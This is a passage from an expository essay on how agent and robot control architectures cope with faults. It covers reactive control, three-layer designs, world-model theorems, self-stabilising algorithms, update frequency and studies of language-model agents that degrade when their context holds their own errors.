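Sensing the four features directly gives the same 96 per cent if each sensor reading also has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Direct sensing helps when fresh readings are more accurate than stored facts, which depends on how fast the scene changes and how good the sensors are.

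Stored facts go out of date. *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat's history of robot control, describes two ways this ruins a plan. The world may change before the plan is ready, or one step may have an unexpected result, so that the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat calls the outcome "running researcher syndrome" because someone has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

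Few people now argue that an agent needs a complete model of its situation. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For example, a floor plan that shows walls and doors but no furniture is still a model. The argument against complete models therefore does not rule out small ones, if the designer can tell in advance which properties will matter.

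### When the needed feature is out of sight

Sensors can miss things. Gat gives the example of a robot that steers by sonar. A smooth wall can reflect the sound away from the robot, so the sonar detects nothing and the robot drives into the wall. A robot that remembers detecting a wall a moment ago can conclude that it is probably still there.

Suppose the sonar misses a wall in one reading out of ten. If the robot treats a path as clear only after three empty readings in a row, it mistakes a wall for a clear path once in a thousand times, provided the misses are independent. They often aren't, because a robot that keeps approaching at the same angle gets the same reflection. An earlier reading from another angle is then more useful than several new ones from the same angle. Requiring three empty readings also makes the robot wait two extra readings after a real obstacle has moved away.

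Sensors can't detect some facts about a situation. Gat quotes a critic, Hartley, who tried Brooks's method and found that very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on context. A hospital robot with an empty tray outside a ward may have just delivered its medicine or not yet collected it. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the robot has to remember what it has done.

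The cognitive scientist David Kirsh made a broader objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, his 1991 reply to Brooks. He accepted that much activity needs no concepts, but argued that to predict what other agents will do, take precautions against a danger it can't yet perceive, or follow advice, an agent must represent things that aren't in front of it. The lecture notes *Brooks: Intelligence without Representation* summarise this kind of objection as the claim that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all require concepts, and therefore representations. For example, if a nurse tells a robot at eleven that the lift will be out of order at noon, the robot can't use the message if it can only react to what it currently senses.

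Brooks's position was less extreme than his paper's title suggests. He called representation the wrong unit of abstraction for the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems, so it may still belong in other parts. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics often thought he was advocating no representation at all.

So the third step holds for many actions but not all, and the fourth needs a condition. An agent should sense a feature directly when it is in view and the sensor is reliable. Otherwise, the agent has to store some information about the feature.

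### Can an agent store a reaction to everything?

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed that designers could work out an agent's reactions beforehand and store them as a universal plan, which assigns an action to every possible situation. An agent that neither plans nor keeps a model can then look up its present situation and take the assigned action.

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that such plans are too big to store. With n sensors that each report yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible situations. If the agent must decide only whether to act or not, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. Ginsberg then counted the electronic circuits that could hold them. A circuit of g gates, each with two inputs, can take at most

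16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

different forms, since each gate is one of 16 types and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. For most plans to have a circuit, this number must be about as large as the number of plans. With 20 sensors, that takes about 31,000 gates. With 50, it takes about 12 trillion.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that storing reactions is an ordinary way to trade memory for speed. He disliked both extremes of that trade but was willing to use more memory than Ginsberg was.

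In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) attacked the counting argument itself. The argument applies to arbitrary plans, in which neighbouring situations may call for unrelated actions, but real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Chapman's demonstration used one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead in a day that copies any stack of blocks. Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead's decision-making part had 152 gates.

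Blockhead manages this by looking at very little. It keeps five markers, each of which points at one place in the image, and everything unmarked is invisible to it. To copy a stack, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it is copying.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and marks that.
3. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of whatever is lying on the block, and puts the pile on the table one block at a time.
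4. It places the free block on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one block, and repeats.

It never matters which blocks are in the pile, so Blockhead doesn't have to distinguish between the countless possible piles. This is good evidence for the third step of the argument, at least in a tidy world.

The Blockhead example has two limits. First, Blockhead reads the blocks' positions and letters straight from the simulation, so it never has to deal with poor light or a half-hidden letter. Chapman admits that its visual system ignores most of the interesting problems in vision. The circuit can be small because another module has already done the hard part, and that module is critical. Second, Blockhead keeps some state. If a fault moved the first marker up by two blocks, the copy would be missing a letter, and the routine Chapman describes has no step for checking the copy against the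 original.

A narrower form of Ginsberg's argument still holds. He imagines stacking blocks near a baby who keeps moving them. A person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in another room, and the best choice depends on details such as whose baby it is. No designer would have stored all these options and details in advance. Chapman concedes similar limits in Pengi, which works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice, and can't recognize some kinds of new situation.

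The two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Ginsberg didn't object to storing reactions for all reasonably likely contingencies, and said the agent would have to plan again when something sufficiently unlikely happened. Chapman agreed that many tasks need plans. A broken part is often an unlikely event that nobody has stored a reaction for.

### How the early robots performed

Robots without models did well at first. According to Gat, they were "zipping around the lab" while conventional robots were still planning. The most ambitious, Herbert, searched an office for empty drink cans and collected them. Gat found no record of Herbert ever completing the whole task without a mistake, and no later robot of the same design matched its abilities.

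Tooth and Rocky III, two robots from the following years, also fetched small objects and ran dozens of trials without failing. They had layers too, but the higher layers gave the lower ones advice instead of overriding their output. Gat, who had published work on both robots, acknowledges that Herbert's task was much harder because it had to find its cans by vision, so the comparison can't show that overriding made Herbert unreliable.

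By 2004, Lussier and colleagues considered Brooks's architecture suitable for toy robots but not for complex critical systems, because it lacked a symbolic representation of the robot and its surroundings. They gave this as an opinion and did not test it. Hannibal, a serious robot with this type of architecture, had 100 sensors and could tolerate broken legs. But it only had to walk, so it is weak evidence that the architecture would suit robots that must schedule observations or follow instructions.

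### Three layers sorted by memory

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a similar compromise. Gat explains it in terms of what each layer of the agent has to remember. Stored information can become inaccurate, so each layer keeps only the kind it needs.

| Layer | What it stores | Example in a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Nothing, or information that soon expires | Follows a wall and stops for obstacles |
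| Sequencer | Memories of what has happened | Tries the next door because the last one was locked |
| Deliberator | Predictions of what will happen | Works out the quickest round of six wards |

The controller links sensors to motors in fast loops. Designers should give any information it stores a time limit, so that a wrong value can cause trouble only until it expires. Preventing every failure is impossible on a real robot, so Gat also requires the controller's programs to detect their own failures, which lets the other layers respond.

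The sequencer chooses which of the controller's programs should run. Each program may have an unintended result, so the sequencer contains instructions for what to do in each case rather than a simple list to work through. It has to keep up with events, so it usually can't search through possible futures.

The deliberator handles slow computations such as planning, and the robot may switch activities several times before one finishes. In Gat's version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls when the planner runs, and the planner's output serves more as advice than as commands.

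The arrangement has a clear advantage over the pipeline when part of the agent fails. If the deliberator crashes, the hospital robot can still follow walls and deal with locked doors, and it might finish its round, though in an inefficient order. But if the sequencer stops, the controller keeps running the last program it received, so the robot could follow a wall indefinitely without delivering anything.

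Combining a planner with a reactive system worked better than Chapman predicted in 1989, when he said it would unite the worst features of both. Lussier and colleagues describe three-layer designs as the type that developers use most often for complex autonomous systems. Wide use doesn't prove that these designs are reliable, but they did let robots take on new tasks without a new control program, which Tooth and Rocky III couldn't do.

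### What the good regulator theorem proves

Some people claim that a theorem published by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby in 1970 settles the dispute over whether an agent needs a model of its surroundings. Their paper was titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were literally true, an agent that kept its surroundings under control would have to contain a model of them.

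The theorem establishes much less. A regulator here observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which mathematically means minimising the outcome's entropy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that Conant and Ashby prove that, under several strong assumptions, the best regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this assignment of actions to states as a model.

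The assignment of actions to states may contain no information about those states. Suppose a medicine cabinet stays at the same temperature whenever its vent is closed, whatever the weather. "Always close the vent" is then a perfect policy and satisfies the theorem, but it assigns the same action to every state, so nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

The researcher John Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by changing the set-up. His regulator makes an observation, stores something about it, and later receives a message that affects which task it faces. It must then act on what it stored and on the message. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the regulator has to store everything the observation revealed about the probabilities of the system's states.

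Suppose the hospital robot glances at a lift and, depending on what it sees, estimates the probability that the lift is working as either 0.9 or 0.6. If taking the lift is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5, the robot can store "take the lift" in both cases. But if it may later learn that the delivery is urgent, and the lift is then worth the risk only above 0.8, the robot must record which case it observed.

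This is a real reason for the robot to have a model, but only when it can't look at the lift again after the message arrives. If the robot can look again, it can follow Brooks's advice and do that instead of storing the probability.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works, even if nobody gave the agent a model.

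They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent observes the state fully.
- The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
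- The agent's choices are deterministic, and depend on its goal and on what has happened so far.
- For every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query the agent with different goals can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

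√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a ward door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The questioner gives the hospital robot a choice of two goals: signal left and then open the door on at most k of ten pushes, or signal right and then open it on more than k. A robot that maximizes its chance of achieving the goal chooses the likelier one. For k = 6, the probability of more than six successes is 65 per cent, so the robot signals right. For k = 7, the probability of at most seven is 62 per cent, so it signals left. The questioner, who has never seen the door, can infer from this switch that it opens about seven times in ten.

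Longer goals allow finer estimates. The table gives the bound for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| Longest goal (sub-goals) | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach immediately after its first action, its choices give no bounds on any transition probability. Choosing left over right shows which action is more likely to reach the goal, but not how likely either one is to reach it.

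The method was also tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the recovered model still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle longer goals. So the result doesn't seem to require competence at every goal, though an environment of 20 states is tiny.

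Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops two of the original theorem's assumptions: that the agent chooses deterministically and that it observes everything. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires δ to be below one half and gives a looser bound. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 sub-goals, the error can be as large as 0.12, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem. A competent agent must therefore still learn about its environment even if it chooses at random.

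### What the theorem leaves out about faults

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. That is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works, but a weaker one to the case for robustness, for several reasons.

Faults are rare, and the theorem guarantees little about rare events. In the table, for goals with 101 sub-goals, the permitted error for an event of probability 0.01 is larger than 0.01, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event and still meet the standard. For a joint that breaks on one step in 10,000, an agent with δ = 0.1 would have to handle goals with about 22,000 sub-goals before the permitted error shrank to that probability.

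The assumptions also exclude permanent damage. If the state includes the condition of the agent's parts, then being able to get from any state to any other means that every broken part can be repaired. If the state leaves that condition out, a break changes the transition probabilities, which must stay fixed for the theorem to hold. Cifuentes keeps both assumptions.

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt is more relevant to faults. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, or a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. A robot that copes with a few kinds of damage falls outside this theorem too, because the theorem applies only to agents that can adapt to a wide range of changes.

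Most importantly, the theorem concerns information in the agent's behaviour and not the way the agent is built. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show whether the agent uses a model to plan. Two robots can make the same choices about the ward door and store them quite differently:

- Robot A stores the number 0.7 and calculates its choice whenever someone offers it a bet.
- Robot B stores a list of eleven choices, one for each k from 0 to 10, and never calculates anything.

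The questioner recovers the same model from A and B, but a memory fault affects them differently. If A's number changes from 0.7 to 0.2, its switch moves from k = 7 to k = 2 and it makes the wrong choice for five values of k, whereas if one of B's entries flips, B makes only one wrong choice. An agent can therefore contain a world model in the theorem's sense without having a single critical module.

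Concentrating knowledge in one place, as Robot A does, makes it easier to damage but also easier to repair. Storing three copies of a single number takes little memory. If someone oils the door so that it opens 90 per cent of the time, A has to correct only that number, while B has to relearn the entries for k = 7 and k = 8 separately.

### Damaged robots with and without models

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models that would explain the result. It then chose a next movement for which the models predicted different results, since that would eliminate the most models. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to devise a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a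 new gait for its changed body.

Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot relied on simulations of its intact body and didn't try to model the damage. The simulations' predictions were wrong once a leg was missing, but they still saved time because the robot corrected them as it went. An inaccurate model does much less harm when the agent checks it before relying on it.

In 2017, Takeshi Kano and colleagues described a robot that used no model of its body. It imitated the brittle star, a relative of the starfish that often loses some of its five arms. Each arm sensed the forces from the ground and pushed when that helped move the robot in the intended direction. When the researchers removed arms, the robot's remaining arms coordinated through these forces, without searching for a new gait.

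| Robot | What it relied on after damage | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (2006) | A model of its own body, revised by experiment | 16 test movements to build a model |
| Hannibal | Models of how healthy sensors behave | One or two step cycles |
| Six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues | Predictions from a simulated intact body | Typically 66 seconds and 8 trials |
| Brittle-star robot (2017) | Reflexes in each arm | A few seconds |

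The robot without a model recovered faster than the one that searched through predictions, but the two had different bodies and different damage. The brittle-star robot's task was easy in one respect, because its arms were alike, any of them could push, and it only had to move in a given direction. The same reflexes would not help a two-wheeled robot that had lost a motor. Hannibal's result also shows that models needn't be slow, as long as they are small and used to answer a narrow question, such as whether a sensor is behaving normally.

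Both the brittle-star robot and the six-legged robot had to move before they could adapt. A spacecraft that tried out its thrusters this way could waste fuel or turn its antenna away from Earth, so it has good reason to work out what has broken before it acts.

### Remote Agent

NASA tested this approach in May 1999, when the Remote Agent program took control of the Deep Space 1 probe. Lussier and colleagues cite it as an example of the three-layer type. A planner produced schedules, an executive carried them out, and a diagnostic module, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its components. When they didn't match, Livingstone looked for the failures that best explained the difference and for a way to restore the lost function.

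The engineers simulated several faults. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, Remote Agent reactivated it. When a sensor gave false information, Remote Agent detected the error and ignored the sensor. When a thruster appeared to be stuck shut, Remote Agent switched to controlling the probe without it. For the sensor and the thruster, retrying would not have helped, and the program had to infer from indirect evidence which part was at fault.

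On 18 May, the day after the experiment began, a real failure in Remote Agent's executive kept it from switching off the probe's ion engine when it should have. Two processes had acted in an order the programmers hadn't allowed for, and they deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The ground team stopped the experiment, traced the cause, and completed the remaining tests in a shorter run on 21 May.

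Livingstone's model covered valves, switches and sensors but not the executive, so a more accurate model of the spacecraft wouldn't have revealed the deadlock. Removing the model wouldn't have prevented it either. The executive had the role of Gat's sequencer, the layer that the others can't replace. A time limit on each wait, like the one on Brooks's suppressing wires, might have let the executive recover without help from Earth, if it had a safe action to take when the time ran out.

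## Continuous updating from observation

An agent that keeps a model of its situation can still limit how long a mistake lasts by checking the world often. That is the idea of continuous updating, but people use the phrase for three different things:

- Refreshing beliefs about the present. The hospital robot reads a wall marker and corrects its position.
- Choosing the action again. The robot finds the lift out of order and takes the ramp.
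- Changing learned parameters. The robot adjusts its estimate of how long the lift usually takes.

The first two limit the damage from a fault, because the next good observation replaces the bad one, but the third can make the damage last longer. Suppose each trip moves the robot's estimate of the lift's speed 1 per cent of the way towards the latest measurement. If its clock is faulty for 100 trips, the estimate moves 63 per cent of the way from the right value to the wrong one. After another 100 trips with a working clock, the estimate is still off by 23 per cent of the gap between the two values.

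### How correction limits an error

Suppose a robot estimates its position by adding up its steps, and each step adds a random error of about 1 cm. The errors partly cancel, so the typical total error after n steps is about √n cm rather than n cm. After 10,000 steps, the robot is off by about 1 m. If it resets its estimate to its exact position every 100 steps, it is typically off by no more than about 10 cm, however far it goes.

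Correction helps even more when the errors all point the same way, as with the wheel counter that missed one turn in ten, because without correction the total error then grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

Wang and colleagues point out that, without feedback, disturbances accumulate unless the controlled system is stable by itself, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. A robot's position estimate does not tend to return to the right value on its own.

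Real corrections are also inexact. If a camera fix is typically 20 cm out and the robot's own estimate is 10 cm out, replacing the estimate with the fix doubles the error. It's better to combine the two, weighting each by one over its squared error. Here the estimate gets 80 per cent of the weight and the fix gets 20 per cent, which reduces the typical error to about 9 cm. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation, repeats this calculation at every update.

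### Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs

An agent that chooses its action again at every moment needs a program that doesn't depend on its place in a sequence of steps. Nilsson (1994), in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent scans the list from the top and carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. It continues that action only while that rule remains the first whose condition is true.

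The programmer writes the list backwards from the goal. The first condition is the goal itself, and its action is to do nothing. Each later action should normally bring about a condition higher up. For the hospital robot, four rules are enough:

1. If the medicine is on the ward's shelf, do nothing.
2. If the robot is holding the medicine and is at the ward, put it on the shelf.
3. If the robot is holding the medicine, drive to the ward.
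4. Otherwise, find the medicine and pick it up.

Now suppose a nurse takes the package off the robot halfway down the corridor and leaves it on a table.

| What has just happened | First true rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The job begins | 4 | Finds the medicine and picks it up |
| It has the medicine | 3 | Drives to the ward |
| The nurse removes the package | 4 | Finds it on the table and picks it up |
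| It has the medicine again | 3 | Drives to the ward |
| It reaches the ward | 2 | Puts the medicine on the shelf |
| The medicine is on the shelf | 1 | Stops |

A robot with a stored plan would have kept driving and arrived with nothing to put on the shelf. The rules don't mention nurses, and they would work equally well if a weak gripper had dropped the medicine. The robot can also benefit from luck, because if the nurse carries the medicine to the ward herself, the condition of rule 1 becomes true and the robot stops.

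Nilsson calls a list universal if at least one of its conditions is true at any given time and every action, when it works normally, achieves a condition higher in the list. A universal list always reaches its goal if there are no errors in sensing or execution. It still gets there with occasional errors, as long as actions don't fail too often.

The guarantee doesn't cover permanent faults. If the gripper can no longer hold anything, the robot picks up and drops the package indefinitely. It would have to count its attempts to notice the pattern, but the four rules don't store any record of past attempts.

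A stuck sensor does the most harm when the first rule in the list depends on it. If the sensor for rule 1 wrongly reports medicine on the shelf, the robot does nothing from then on, even though every other part works. The sensor that detects success is therefore a critical module.

Nilsson tested such programs on simulated construction robots and on a real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors. The real robot followed walls and corridors despite occasional extreme errors in its range readings and people's deliberate attempts to confuse it. He gives no success rates. He also found the programs somewhat hard to debug, because they sometimes worked rather well with mistakes still in them. A mistake might have no visible effect until someone used the program as part of a larger one.

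### Dijkstra's self-stabilising ring

Nilsson's guarantee covers one agent working towards a goal. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proved something similar about groups of machines that have to take turns. *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1974) defines a system as self-stabilising if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, regardless of its starting state or the order of the moves.

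Imagine three robots, A, B and C, that share a lift and must use it one at a time. They stand in a ring in which each can read only the number stored by the one before it: B reads A, C reads B, and A reads C. The numbers are 0, 1 or 2. Dijkstra's rules are:

- A has the turn if its number equals C's. When it has finished, it adds 1 to its own number, going from 2 back to 0.
- B has the turn if its number differs from A's. When it has finished, it copies A's number.
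- C has the turn if its number differs from B's. When it has finished, it copies B's number.

The numbers start at 0, 0, 0, and only A has the turn. A moves, which changes the numbers to 1, 0, 0 and gives B the turn. B's move changes them to 1, 1, 0 and gives C the turn. C's move changes them to 1, 1, 1, and A has the turn again.

Suppose a burst of radiation changes B's number from 0 to 2 when all three should be 0.

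| Numbers (A, B, C) | Who has the turn | Who moves next |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 0 | A, B and C | A |
| 1, 2, 0 | B and C | B |
| 1, 1, 0 | C | C |
| 1, 1, 1 | A | A |

After two moves, only one robot has the turn. Three robots can have 27 combinations of numbers. In 15 of these, exactly one robot has the turn, and every move leads to another of the 15. The other 12 lead to one of the 15 within two moves, whichever robot goes first. Dijkstra's rules also work for larger rings if there are at least as many numbers as robots.

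No robot detects the fault, and none can see the whole ring. But one robot has to be different from the others, which Dijkstra says was the crucial discovery.

A designer who uses this method doesn't have to predict what each fault will do. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015), a blog post, describes the method as assuming that the state can be corrupted in any way and designing one recovery that handles every case. The designer then doesn't need to store a plan for each fault history, which was impractical because there are too many.

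The guarantee covers eventual recovery but doesn't mask the fault, so two robots might enter the lift together before the numbers settle. It also covers only wrong numbers, not a machine that stops following its rule. If B's computer dies, the turn eventually reaches B and stays there. Every machine in the ring is therefore a critical module for taking turns, although a wrong number in any of them can't do lasting harm.

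### Acting on states and acting on events

An agent can learn about the world from reports of the world's current state or from reports of changes. Engineers call a controller level-triggered if it responds to the state and edge-triggered if it responds to changes. The difference matters most when a message is lost.

Suppose a fire door sends the hospital robot a message only when the door opens or closes. If a "closed" message is lost, the robot will treat the door as open until the door next moves, which could be hours later. If the door instead reports its position every second, the next report corrects the error one second later.

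The effect is worse for a running count. If a storeroom sends "one box added" and the message is lost, the robot's count stays one too low until someone recounts the boxes. If the message arrives twice, the count is one too high. If each message instead gives the total number of boxes, a duplicate does no harm and the next message corrects for a lost one. The robot's wheel counter has the same weakness as the running count because it adds up turns, while a wall marker gives the robot's position directly.

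Reporting the full state requires more messages. The table is for a door that moves 20 times a day and a network that loses one message in 100.

| What the door sends | Messages a day | Time the robot is wrong each day |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only | 20 | About 14 minutes |
| Its position every second | 86,400 | About 10 seconds |
| Changes, plus its position every minute | 1,460 | About 6 seconds |

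The mixture does best here because the change messages are immediate and the regular reports repair the rare losses.

State reports can miss events that leave no trace. If a nurse presses a call button for half a second and the robot checks it once a second, the robot may miss the press. The usual solution is to turn the event into a state, for instance with a light that stays on until the robot arrives.

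### How often to reconsider

Observing and choosing take time, so an agent that keeps reconsidering its plan has less time to act. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off with simulated agents on a grid where holes appear and the agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. Bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before reconsidering, did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity, did better when it changed quickly.

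A simple model shows why. Suppose an agent stops for c seconds every T seconds to reconsider, and its plan goes out of date every τ seconds on average. It loses a fraction c/T of its time to thinking. After a change, it also follows a useless plan for about T/2 seconds before it notices. As long as T is short compared with τ, the total fraction lost is roughly

c/T + T/(2τ)

which is smallest when T = √(2cτ). An agent whose world changes 100 times faster should therefore reconsider only ten times as often.

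With c = 0.5 seconds, three agents would lose these shares of their time:

| Plan goes out of date every | Reconsiders every 100 s | Every 10 s | Every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 100 seconds | 37% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 second | 99% | 91% | 68% |

In the last row even the best agent wastes most of its time, because the world changes almost as fast as the agent can think. Thinking faster would help it more than choosing a better interval.

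Kinny and Georgeff's experiments also supported filtering, in which the agent ignores most changes and reconsiders only for those likely to matter. Suppose the agent in the middle row can test in 0.01 seconds whether its plan still makes sense. If it runs the test every 1.4 seconds and does the full half-second of thinking only when the test fails, its losses fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. But a test that looks only for blocked corridors won't detect that a nurse has cancelled the delivery.

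### Dithering and computing time

An agent that switches plans too readily can fail to finish anything. Suppose two routes to the ward take about 60 seconds each, and the robot's estimates vary by a few seconds from moment to moment. If it always heads for the route that currently looks faster, it may turn back and forth at the junction.

The standard remedy for switching back and forth is hysteresis, which means switching only when the alternative is better by a set margin. A robot might change routes only if the other route looks at least ten seconds faster. It will sometimes stay on a route that is a few seconds slower, but it will arrive. Nilsson assumed that his robots' conditions had some hysteresis, to damp the oscillation that engineers call hunting.

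He also warned against conditions that are stricter than necessary, because an action can make its own condition false. If a robot may drive only while it faces its target exactly, any wobble makes it stop and turn. It then drives a few centimetres, wobbles and stops again.

Nilsson considered computing time the main limitation of his method. The agent keeps evaluating every condition at every level of its program, although most of them are irrelevant at any moment. The method assumes that this takes very little time compared with the pace of events. If a robot needs 0.2 seconds to go through its conditions and moves at one metre a second, it travels 20 cm while making each decision, which is fine in an empty corridor but not beside a staircase.

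### When the update is wrong

Frequent updating replaces old errors with new information, but if the new information is wrong, the error affects everything the agent does next. Suppose the marker reader mistakes one ward for another and reports a position 30 m away. If the robot fully accepts every reading, its position estimate is now wrong by 30 m. If it gives the reading a weight of 20 per cent, the estimate is still wrong by 6 m, because that weight was chosen for ordinary errors of about 20 cm, not for a misread sign.

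The robot can reject readings that are too far from what it expects, say more than 50 cm. This filters out the misread marker, but if someone carries the robot to another floor, every correct reading will be more than 50 cm from where it believes it is, so it will reject them all and stay lost. It therefore needs a rule for when to accept a surprising position, such as after several different markers agree on it. Hannibal's running score for each sensor was a similar compromise between ignoring odd readings and responding to real changes.

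A slow drift also goes undetected. If a sensor's error grows by 1 cm between readings, each reading is close enough to the last to look normal, and the robot's belief follows the sensor. After 400 readings, that belief is off by about 4 m. As with the faulty wheel counter, only an independent source can reveal the error.

An agent can also corrupt its model by updating it from its own actions instead of from what it senses. Nilsson's robots acted on a model built from sensor data, and he warned that the system could become unstable if actions changed the model directly. Suppose the hospital robot records "medicine delivered" whenever it opens its gripper above the shelf. If the package sticks to the gripper, the false record satisfies rule 1, and the robot stops while still holding the medicine.

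### Language models that read their own mistakes

Agents built on language models continuously update in this way. At each step, the model reads its context, a text containing its instructions, its earlier outputs and the results of its actions. The model uses this text as its description of the situation, and has written much of it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested what happens when the context contains the model's own errors. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This took no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more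 than half the time.

This is partly because errors compound. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake, or about 69 steps at p = 0.99. But the models also got worse at individual steps as they went on. A step counted as right if the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake didn't make every later step count as wrong.

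To find out why models became less accurate over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the context with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the context contained no errors, very large models stayed nearly perfect, but smaller ones still did worse than at the start, so the length of the context was part of the problem. Adding more errors made all these models less accurate, including the largest. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes will probably contain more.

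Feedback of this kind can multiply a small error rate. Suppose a model errs at a rate of a when its context is clean, and the rate rises by b times the share of errors already there. The error rate then settles at

a / (1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. With a = 2 per cent, it settles at 4 per cent if b = 0.5 and at 20 per cent if b = 0.9. These figures are invented, but they show how a model that is accurate on single steps could become unreliable over a long task.

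Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer avoided the effect. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in view was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For the other models, removing the earlier turns from the context helped, while asking them to check their answers solved only part of the problem. Many newer models reason before they act, so the original result may overstate the danger for them, at least in a task as simple as addition.

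Removing old errors hurts an agent when it still needs the information in them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and notes that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong.

### A clean record of a world that is still wrong

Deleting a mistake from the record doesn't remove its effects from the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, in situations where the record didn't match the world. They stopped an agent mid-task, edited its history or its surroundings, and let a model continue from there.

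In one experiment, an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had entered a wrong value. The researchers looked at the next few entries that still needed filling or correcting, usually three, and measured how many were right at the end. With the history unchanged, the models got 50 per cent right. When the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, they got 44 per cent right. When the history kept the mistake and a note explained it and gave the correct value, they got 66 per cent right. An equally long note with no information made almost no difference.

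So the same correct value helped in one place and hurt in another. The comparison doesn't isolate truth as the cause, because the helpful note also came from the user, not the agent's own record. Most of the note's benefit was at the entry it named.

The second experiment resembles the case of the lost message. After an agent used an app to change a database, the researchers varied whether it saw a success or failure message and, separately, whether the change was really in the database. The table gives the share of whole tasks that two models completed.

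| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the message was true, so they relied on it to some extent. But they also checked whether the change had been made. After a success message, they repeated the request in 53 per cent of runs if the change was missing and in 10 per cent if it was there.

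A false failure message caused a different kind of damage, duplicate rows in the database. In tasks where the change had added a row, claude-sonnet-5 added it again in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent after a true success message. The failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, which may have made the effect stronger than a vaguer error would.

Such disagreements also occur by accident. In 393 of the 1,074 grid-task runs that agents had declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent had confirmed as entered in its own record. An agent can guard against this by reading the actual grid before it stops.

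### How much of AEROS is plain retrying

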